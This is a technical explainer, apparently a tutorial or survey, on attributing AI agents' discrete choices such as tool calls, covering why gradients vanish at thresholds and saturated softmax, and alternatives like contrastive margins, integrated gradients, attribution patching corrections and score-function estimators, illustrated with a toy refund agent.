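# Explaining discrete choices of AI agents when gradients are uninformative

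## What does it mean to explain a discrete choice by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling outside software and reading the results until it gives an answer or stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, search the web, edit code and update records. Much of what an agent does is a discrete choice, meaning an output that takes one of a few separate values. For example, an agent chooses whether to call a tool or write a reply, whether to refuse a request or comply with it, and whether to look up an order or pass the case to a human.

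Explaining an AI agent's discrete choice means identifying what it depended on, such as a message, a stored memory, an earlier step or some internal state of the model. Such explanations are needed in practice because an agent that wrongly issues a refund produces no error message, and the log records only that the refund went out. Some of the best-known methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models measure how the output changes when the input changes very slightly, but such a small change usually doesn't affect which of two tools an agent chooses.

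### From text to action

The model inside an agent takes in text and puts out text. It receives everything relevant to the task as one long sequence: standing instructions from the operator, the conversation so far, retrieved documents or memories, the results of earlier tool calls, and descriptions of the available tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, so their wording can affect a choice just as a customer's message can. A context part is any piece of this text that can be removed, such as a message, a memory, a tool result or a tool description.

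The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To continue the text, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and this score is the token's logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work through the arithmetic for a customer-support agent with four options. Their invented logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

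$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At a temperature of 1, the four options have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same logits, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Each option's probability also depends on the other options' logits, because the denominator sums over all of them. If a sentence in the input raised only the logit for escalation, the probability of a lookup would fall.

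With just two options, $a$ and $b$, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the difference between their logits:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(z_a-z_b)/T\right)}$$

That difference, $z_a - z_b$, is the margin of $a$ over $b$. When the margin is zero, the two options are equally likely. If the agent in the tutorial could only look up the order or escalate, its margin of 1.15 would give the lookup a probability of about 0.76 at a temperature of 1.

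A procedure called decoding then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the tutorial's agent would escalate about one time in five, even though the lookup is more probable. The chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new logits, repeating until the output is complete. Real tool names usually span several tokens, and as Hydari and Iqbal note, two runs diverge at the first token that differs. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical runs either, because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the logits slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one is picked.

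The model's output is only text, and ordinary software has to parse it before anything happens. A tool call is structured text that requests an operation. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines it as a tool name together with arguments, which the surrounding system executes before adding the result to the context. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program sends the conversation and the list of tools, receives a reply containing a tool call, runs the operation, returns the result and asks the model to continue. The loop ends when a reply has a stop reason other than a tool call, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. A model can also refuse in plain prose, in which case a person or another program has to read the reply and label it.

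Agents also differ in the format of their tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares agents that write each call as a JSON object with agents that write a Python script for the surrounding loop to execute. In a script, the tool's name may appear many lines down, so the token that determines the action can be in quite different places in two systems that take the same action.

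Each tool call returns its result as new text, and the cycle starts again. The agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

### One action, several targets

Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation and somebody asks why. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* to show that the question is incomplete. The choice of the cancellation tool rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number in the same call comes from the customer's original request. A single ranking of "what mattered" would mix these sources. Liu and colleagues therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. They assembled 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy lay behind an action, where the value of an argument came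 from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. They answer these questions by tracing the visible record of the run, which they say differs from tracing causes inside the model.

The target of an explanation is the exact quantity it is about. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this the "estimand", a term from statistics, and want researchers to state it before making any claim about how a model works. There are at least four possible targets for an explanation of a tool call.

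One discrete choice is whether the agent calls a tool at all. In the automatic mode of OpenAI's interface, the model may call no tool, one or several. Other modes require at least one call, force a particular function, or forbid calls. When the operator requires a call, that requirement explains why the model called a tool, but why it chose that particular tool still needs explaining. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) isolates the choice to call a tool by running each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the decision left to the model. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the tool helped on that task, but not why the model called it.

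In some models, the choice to be explained is the choice of a single token. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that begins each tool call with a special marker. When the model runs without visible reasoning, its first output token is this marker if it calls a tool and ordinary text if it doesn't. Replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" in coding requests lowered the marker's mean logit from 32.28 to 25.11, and the model answered in prose. Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of requests in which the swap changed the choice, so the figures show how sharp the switch can be but are little evidence of how often one verb is decisive in ordinary use.

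Another target is the agent's choice of tool. To explain why the agent looked up the order, we have to name the alternative we are comparing the lookup with. In the tutorial's example, the lookup has a margin of 1.15 over escalation and 3.5 over denial. Its log-odds against all the other options together, the logarithm of its probability divided by their combined probability, are 0.56. One part of the context can affect these three quantities differently. A note that the customer is entitled to help, for example, might widen the margin over denial without changing the margin over escalation. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents in general. Asking which features influenced the output is enough for an ordinary classifier, but explaining an agent's action means asking why it took that action now, relative to the available alternatives,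 given its memory, tools and observations.

Each argument of the call is also a target for explanation. A refund call might contain an order number copied from the customer's message, an amount taken from a policy and a reason the agent wrote itself.

Finally, some outcomes can only be judged from the whole record rather than a single token, such as whether an agent kept track of the facts, used its tools correctly or stayed with the user's intent. Chaduvula and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It read each trajectory without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked a violation or no violation under each of several headings. An explanation of such a label has to account for both the agent's conduct and the judge's reading of it, because a change in either could change the label.

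### A toy refund agent

A toy model, small enough to check by hand, helps to keep the different kinds of explanation apart. A support agent adds up the evidence for a refund and issues one when the score is at least 5. A complaint from the customer adds 4. A memory of past praise for refunds adds 3, and a policy note adds 2. If $C$, $M$ and $P$ each equal 1 when the complaint, the memory or the policy note is present and 0 when it is absent, then

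$$s = 4C + 3M + 2P, \qquad \text{refund if } s \geq 5$$

All three are present. The score is 9, and the agent issues the refund.

The numbers are invented, but the troublesome memory is modeled on a scenario sketched in *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). No language model keeps a visible tally like this one, and in a real agent the effect of one part of the context often depends on the other parts in ways that a sum can't capture. The toy example also has no randomness. It is useful because its rule is visible, so anyone can compare a method's output with what the agent actually does. The target here is whether the agent issues the refund. The score is a separate target, even though it determines whether the refund is issued.

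### Attribution and the three questions

Attribution means scoring a part of the input, the history or the model by how much it contributed to an output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods by what they score: features of the input, examples in the training data, or components inside the model such as neurons and layers. They find much the same techniques in all three areas, mainly removing things, taking gradients and fitting linear approximations. Qian and colleagues apply attribution to agents. They take one action from a finished run and score every earlier message, memory, thought and tool result by how much it contributed to that action, whether or not anything went wrong.

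The word "contributed" covers several questions that people tend to run together.

An auditor may want to know what change would have led the agent not to issue the refund. A changed version of the situation that produces a different result is called a counterfactual. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives a standard example, in which the explanation for a declined application is that a sufficiently higher monthly income would have reversed the decision. An auditor can find counterfactuals by trying other inputs, without access to the inside of the model. For the toy agent, a counterfactual explanation would name the part of the context, or the combination of parts, whose absence stops the refund. This kind of explanation describes a change to the situation rather than giving a score, and a choice may have more than one.

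A different question is how much of the credit or blame for the agent's refund belongs to the complaint, how much to the memory and how much to the policy note. The answer is a set of numbers that depend on a rule for dividing the total and on what the actual case is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the word "attribution" only for this task of dividing up a single prediction. They argue that every method relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. A missing memory could be a blank space, a neutral sentence of the same length, or a memory from another customer's file, and each may yield different scores. Disagreements between methods are large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below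 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order.

An intervention means setting a variable by hand and rerunning everything after it. The variable might be an input, as when an engineer deletes the memory and restarts the agent from that point, or a tool result or a pattern of activity within the model. An intervention supports a causal claim that a credit score alone does not. Sarpong and Commey call confusing the two a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

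Joshi and colleagues use refusals to distinguish associations, interventions and counterfactuals. If some internal state of a model predicts whether the model will refuse, that association shows only that an observer can predict the refusal from the state. If researchers overwrite the state and the rate of refusal changes, they have shown that the intervention has an effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. A counterfactual claim also involves a change, but it concerns one particular case, for example that on a prompt where the model gave harmful help, a specific change to the state would have made it refuse. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, but Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability researchers often write as though it does.

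For the toy agent the gap hardly matters, because the same input always produces the same choice. It matters more for an agent that samples its tokens. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run is repeatable if the model, the context, the numerical conditions and the stream of pseudo-random numbers stay fixed, but a commercial service rarely lets an outsider hold all of these constant, and live databases and web pages change between runs. An auditor can usually learn only that such an agent would have issued the refund less often without the memory, and finding out how much less often takes many runs of the changed case.

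## Why does the gradient vanish at a discrete choice?

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through a model, so scoring thousands of inputs at once takes little compute. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can change by tiny amounts even though the token itself can't.

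The gradient of an agent's discrete choice can be zero or nearly zero with respect to every part of the context, including the parts that the choice depended on. This can happen because the choice is a step function of the model's scores, because the model is so confident that its probabilities have levelled off, or because a sampled token or a tool result comes between the input and the action.

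### A threshold is flat on both sides

The toy refund agent issues a refund when its score reaches 5. Let $R$ be 1 if the refund goes out and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C$, $M$ and $P$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that 0.99 stands for a slightly weakened complaint. With all three parts present, the score is 9. Weakening the complaint by 1% lowers the score to 8.96, and the refund still goes out. The chain rule gives the same result:

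$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial C} = \frac{dR}{ds}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial C} = 0 \times 4 = 0$$

The memory and the policy note also get zero, and so would a detail with no weight in the score, such as the customer's first name. Yet without the complaint and the memory, the score would be 2 and the agent would issue no refund. The slope is still zero just above the threshold, at a score of 5.01, although a very small loss of evidence would reverse the decision. At exactly 5, the function jumps and has no derivative.

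Greedy decoding is a threshold of this kind. An agent choosing between two tools calls the one with the positive margin. A margin of 0.01 produces the same call as a margin of 8, and the slope is zero in both cases.

### Confident choices give weak signals

An auditor can avoid the step by explaining the probability of the choice instead of the choice itself. With two options and a temperature of 1, the probability is the sigmoid of the margin $m$, which is a smooth curve with the slope

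$$\frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

| Margin | Probability of the chosen option | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The slope is largest when the agent is undecided and about 750 times smaller at a margin of 8, a flattening called saturation. Suppose deleting one message would lower the margin from 8 to −1. The probability would fall from 0.9997 to 0.27, a drop of 0.73, but multiplying the slope at 8 by the change of 9 predicts a drop of only 0.003. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary classifiers, where once the probability passes about 0.99, a case ten times as far from the decision boundary gets practically the same score. Lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper around zero and flatter elsewhere, until it approaches the step function of greedy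 decoding.

Sarpong and Commey point out that saturation affects any method that relies on the gradient at a single point. They distinguish it from gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients fluctuate almost like noise from one input to the next. A shattered gradient can be large and still be a poor guide to what mattered.

Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't remove the problem, because the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the margin is $1-p$, which is also about 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this effect in a related task, tracing a model's answer to the training documents it came from. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, and its gradient equals $1-p$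 times the gradient of the negative log-odds. Tokens that the model predicted confidently therefore contributed almost nothing, even where they stated the fact in question. In one example, a responsible document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 under cross-entropy and first under log-odds. In a harder test with distracting documents, switching to log-odds raised the share of responsible documents that a simple gradient method recovered from 0.01 to 0.35. The share reached 1.00 only when they also restricted each document's score to its ten highest-scoring tokens, so saturation was only part of the problem.

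### Sampled tokens and tool results break the chain

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps in a calculation, so it fails when a step has no derivative, as happens in an agent's run. Suppose a customer's first message includes an order number. The agent searches for the number, finds a record showing a late delivery, and issues a refund. Between the message and the refund, the decoder samples tokens and a database looks up a string, and neither operation has a derivative that the software could pass back.

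A gradient still runs from the refund to the first message, because the message remains in the context when the agent makes its final choice. But that gradient is computed with the search and the record as fixed text, so it includes only the order number's direct influence on the last step. It omits the order number's influence through the search, which may be the only influence it had.

The same omission affects text that a model generates without tools. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that methods usually score the prompt's direct effect on each generated token and discard the effects of generated tokens on one another. To build their graph, they score every earlier token at every step, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to sum to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path back to the prompt.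 On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they report average improvements of up to 40% in the quality of the explanations. Setting negative scores to zero removes evidence against a choice, and Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation. The graph also contains only prompt tokens and generated tokens, so it can't represent what a database does with a query.

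Statisticians have a way to estimate a gradient across a random draw. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) sets out the general case, and *Backprop-Q* (2018) describes the most widely applicable estimator, called REINFORCE or the score-function estimator:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

$z$ is everything the agent sampled during a run, $f(z)$ is the outcome, for example 1 for a refund and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers whose influence we want to know. The estimator needs only the value of $f$, so the tools can be black boxes. It requires many runs, and it describes the average outcome over those runs rather than the outcome in the log. Saturation also affects this estimator. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows that the gradient of an outcome's probability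 is that probability multiplied by a direction, and that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes as a model's behaviour approaches saturation.

Another approach replaces the discrete draw with a continuous one, as *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) does for training. An agent using this approach would pass on a blend of two tool names, which no real tool could execute.

### Which targets still have a gradient

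Language models can have useful gradients where they make discrete choices. The calculation from embeddings to logits is differentiable, and the problem arises in how the logits are used afterwards. For a choice between two options at a temperature of 1, the possible targets compare as follows.

| Target | Gradient | Factor at a margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which option greedy decoding picks | Zero, or undefined at a tie | 0 |
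| Probability of the chosen option | $p(1-p)$ times the margin's gradient | 0.0003 |
| Log-probability of the chosen option | $1-p$ times the margin's gradient | 0.0003 |
| Margin | Available in full | 1 |
| A later action, by way of a sampled token or tool result | None along that route | – |

Using the margin as the target removes the saturation at the output, but a language model also has softmax functions inside it. Its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, use a softmax to divide their attention among the earlier ones. When nearly all the attention goes to one token, that softmax is saturated too.

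### Attribution patching

Researchers have measured how far gradients go wrong inside models by comparing them with a direct test called activation patching. They run a model on two matched prompts, copy one component's internal state from one run into the other, let the rest of the model recompute, and record the change in the output. Each component needs its own run. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron states for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

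Attribution patching replaces all those swaps with an estimate from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M$ is the output score, $a$ a component's state and $\delta$ the difference between its states in the two runs, the real effect of the swap and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line over the whole distance $\delta$. Its error is

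$$\Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the score and so describes how the slope itself changes. The remainder $\Phi$ grows with the cube of the size of the swap.

Early results were mixed. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the method to find which connections in small models mattered for a task. Overall, it recovered the known connections better than a slower method based on real patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, its estimates matched the results of real patching poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. In the cases they examined closely, the slope was steep at the starting point and levelled off later, the opposite of saturation, so the estimate was too large. They also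 warn against using the distance from the model's original output as the score, because that distance is at its minimum of zero before anything changes, so every slope is zero.

Kramár and colleagues concentrated on estimates that were too small, because checking the top of the ranking with real patching exposes components that don't belong there but misses important ones ranked near the bottom. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, they traced many such misses to saturated attention, where swapping a state could redirect a head's attention completely even though the slope at the original state was nearly flat. Their variant, AtP\*, recalculates the attention softmax exactly after each swap and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Other misses arose where a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect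 effect through later layers nearly cancelled, so that a small error in either could wipe out the estimate. For those, AtP\* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the results.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local repairs miss most of the error. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response to a swap was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, with almost no correlation between the two. They therefore calculate the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ for the whole network and add it to the estimate. They compute it with a Hessian-vector product, a standard technique that avoids building the full table of second derivatives and takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. For large swaps, they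 divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks included completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and completing factual statements. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

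| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction. But on factual statements the correction left most of the error in place, and on Pythia-410M a single correction step more than doubled the error, because the swaps were too large for a second-order formula. The second-order term also helps little deep in the sigmoid's saturated region, where both the slope and the curvature are close to zero. When the margin falls from 8 to −1, the slope predicts a drop in probability of 0.003, and adding the second-order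 term raises this to 0.017, but the real drop is 0.73.

Changing the target from the probability to the raw logit helped only modestly. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, it reduced the error in the estimates from 41% to 33%, with overlapping margins of error.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to help detect unreliable estimates. They divide its size by that of the first estimate and distrust that estimate when the ratio is high. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

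Swapping a few activations for real can also correct some of the error in gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small, representative sample of neurons, take the median error of the estimates, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. It also did better than the second-order corrections they tested. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by more than 75% on factual statements, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

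All these tests used short prompts with a known next token, so their error rates may not carry over to an agent choosing a tool after pages of context. The tests also don't rule out every use of gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to train a ranking of a model's components. The method repeatedly swaps the states of low-ranked components, partly or almost wholly, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its first training step is equivalent to an ordinary gradient score, but the later steps repeatedly measure the model after substantial changes, which a single gradient cannot do.

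## What can a gradient still show if it is taken of something else?

The gradient of an agent's tool choice is zero, but some related quantities have useful gradients. An auditor can differentiate the margin between the chosen action and a specific alternative, add up gradients along a path from another input to the actual one, or estimate how the average outcome of many runs would change. The auditor can also use gradients from a model other than the one that acted, which is useful because many agents run on models whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

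### The margin over a named alternative

At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the margin, so the margin keeps its full gradient even when the agent is confident. For the toy refund agent, the margin of issuing the refund over withholding it is $4C+3M+2P-5$, with slopes of 4, 3 and 2. These slopes show how strongly each part affects the margin, but not whether the agent would have issued the refund without it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would leave all three slopes unchanged, but the agent would then issue the refund only if every part were present.

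Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this subtraction to language models. In one example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually favour the word just before the prediction. Here that is "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not why the verb is "barking". When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" counted in favour of "barking", and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

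They also used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. For example, "teenagers" should determine the choice between "themselves" and "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the word and the prediction. This is encouraging for agents with long contexts, though the tests used only single sentences.

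The choice of alternative matters just as much for an agent. A customer's demand for immediate action might raise the logits of every tool by the same amount. The demand would then score highly if the alternative were a written reply, and near zero if the alternative were another tool. Both scores would be correct, because the first measures the demand's effect on whether the agent calls a tool rather than replying, and the second measures its effect on which tool the agent calls.

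In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on realistic failures. These included 300 by Qwen3-4B on GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as messaging and calendars. The inputs for these 300 failures averaged 12,374 tokens. Four language models proposed the first token at which each run went wrong, and people checked the proposals. Substituting the alternative token had to put the run back on a correct course, and the wrong token had to lead the alternative by a margin of more than 1.

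Only 17% of the GAIA2 failures met these conditions. The main obstacle was the lack of an alternative, which ruled out 68% of the failures. The rule may be stricter than necessary. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures from across their benchmarks, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong choice stayed the same.

For most of the remaining GAIA2 failures, the researchers judged that the input tokens' scores revealed what had gone wrong. Most often, the model had given too little weight to something relevant. Such judgements are open to interpretation. On the three other benchmarks, two annotators at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of their judgements. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of a later set.

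A better target doesn't make the gradient a better estimate of what a large change would do. Tan and colleagues therefore relied mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the margin backward through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. They took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with their version of LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in about 3% of cases. In one example, a model wrote a comma in a Shakespearean travel itinerary although the user had forbidden commas. Words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" scored highly with the plain gradient, while "not allowed" and "commas" did with LRP. The test had no random ordering as a control, so it shows which method did better but not how much either improves on chance.

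### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat gradients by measuring them at many points instead of one. In their example, a function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output isn't 0. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

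$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the path crosses the interval where the function rises, so $x$ gets a score of 1. If the function has no jumps, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

The refund threshold is a jump. The gradient is zero everywhere else on the path, so the integral gives each part of the context zero. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, met the same obstacle in loan-scoring models built from decision trees, and proposed an extension. As *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes it, the extension handles jumps that occur when a single feature crosses a fixed value. The refund depends on a weighted sum of three features, so a simpler remedy here is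 to replace the step with a steep sigmoid:

$$R_k(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-k(s-5)\right)}$$

The larger $k$ is, the closer this curve comes to the original step. If the baseline is a context with none of the three parts, then at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path $C=M=P=\alpha$, and the score is $9\alpha$. The complaint's share is

$$\mathrm{IG}_C=\int_0^1 4\,R_k'(9\alpha)\,d\alpha=\frac{4}{9}\big[R_k(9)-R_k(0)\big]$$

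As $k$ grows, $R_k(9)$ approaches 1 and $R_k(0)$ approaches 0, so the complaint's share of the credit approaches 4/9. The same calculation gives 3/9 for the memory and 2/9 for the policy note. With a gentle slope of $k=1$, the shares are already 0.433, 0.325 and 0.217.

The threshold determines which parts are necessary for the refund, but it does not affect these numbers. Any threshold above 0 and below 9 gives the same limiting shares, because the path crosses it once and the parts contribute to the score in the same proportions throughout. The numbers are therefore less informative than they look next to three zeros.

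| Threshold | What the refund needs | Limiting shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one part | 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 |
| 5 | Any two parts | 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 |
| 6.5 | The complaint and the memory | 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 |
| 8 | All three parts | 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 |

At the actual threshold of 5, the three parts are interchangeable, but the complaint gets twice as much credit as the policy note. At a threshold of 6.5, adding or removing the policy note never changes the decision, yet the note still gets 2/9 of the credit. Integrated gradients would give zero credit to an input that had no effect anywhere, but its path passes through fractions of a message, which no real agent receives, and the policy note can change the decision when the other parts are fractional. For example, with seven-tenths of a complaint and seven-tenths of a memory, the score is 4.9, and a full policy note raises it to 6.9, enough for a refund.

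The shares follow from a rule the method is meant to satisfy. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality among its axioms, which in this example means that contributions that add up receive credit according to their size. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight path because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and presents four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class. Such axioms can justify a way of dividing credit, but they can't show that removing the complaint would have stopped the refund.

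The baseline also affects the answer. If the operator puts the policy note in every conversation, an auditor might reasonably include it in the baseline. The score then rises from 2 to 9, and the complaint gets 4/7 of the increase, the memory gets 3/7 and the policy note gets none. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline, which isn't a message anyone could send.

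In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The approximation can fail when the curve is very steep. With $k=100$, the midpoints of 20 equal steps along the refund agent's path all fall where the curve is flat, so the scores add up to almost zero instead of 1. Completeness lets an auditor detect this error by comparing the total with the real change in the output.

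### Averaging over sampled runs

For influence that passes through a sampled token or a tool result, an auditor still needs the score-function estimator. With $N$ complete runs $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and a constant $\beta$ subtracted from each outcome, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(z_n)-\beta\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_n)$$

Here $\theta$ might be the numbers in a message's embedding, and $f$ is again 1 for a refund and 0 otherwise. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that $\beta$ doesn't change the estimate's expected value, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, but a good choice of $\beta$ reduces the noise. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sampled tokens. Tool results add no term of their own if $\theta$ affects them only through the agent's calls.

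The estimator is right on average but often very noisy, especially in long runs. Suppose an agent samples 400 tokens, each from two equally likely options, and only the first determines whether it issues a refund. Suppose also that $\theta$ shifts all 400 margins equally. The true gradient is 0.25, but with $\beta=0$ the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of about 7.1, because the 399 irrelevant tokens add noise. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 80,000 runs. Setting $\beta$ to the average outcome, 0.5, halves that number. If the agent sampled only the decisive token, 100 runs would be enough even with $\beta=0$.

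For comparison, measuring one message's effect on a refund rate near 50% with the same standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 runs with the message and 800 without it. The estimator can score every part of the context from one set of runs, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

Less noisy estimators exist, but they have other limitations. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) describes straight-through estimators, which keep the sampled value but introduce bias by substituting an artificial derivative on the backward pass. Replacing the sample with a continuous blend also introduces bias, and lowering the temperature to reduce that bias can make the gradient noisier. The paper's own estimators are exact when the outcome is a low-degree polynomial of the sampled value. All of these methods also need a derivative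 for whatever happens after the draw, so they don't work when that step is a database lookup, which has no derivative.

### Gradients from a stand-in model

If the acting model's weights are closed, an auditor can't compute its gradients, so Liu and colleagues tested whether small open models could supply useful ones. The small model reads the recorded history, then a prompt to choose which of two actions the assistant should take next. One is the recorded action, and the other is an alternative that a template builds from the auditor's question. For a question about policy, the alternative is to defer the action and keep satisfying any preconditions. For a question about where an argument came from, the alternative is to act without committing to the argument's value.

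The prompt labels the options A and B, so the target is a margin between two tokens. A model may favour one label for reasons unrelated to the actions, so Liu and colleagues swap the labels and average the two margins:

$$J=\tfrac12\left(M^{(A)}+M^{(B)}\right)$$

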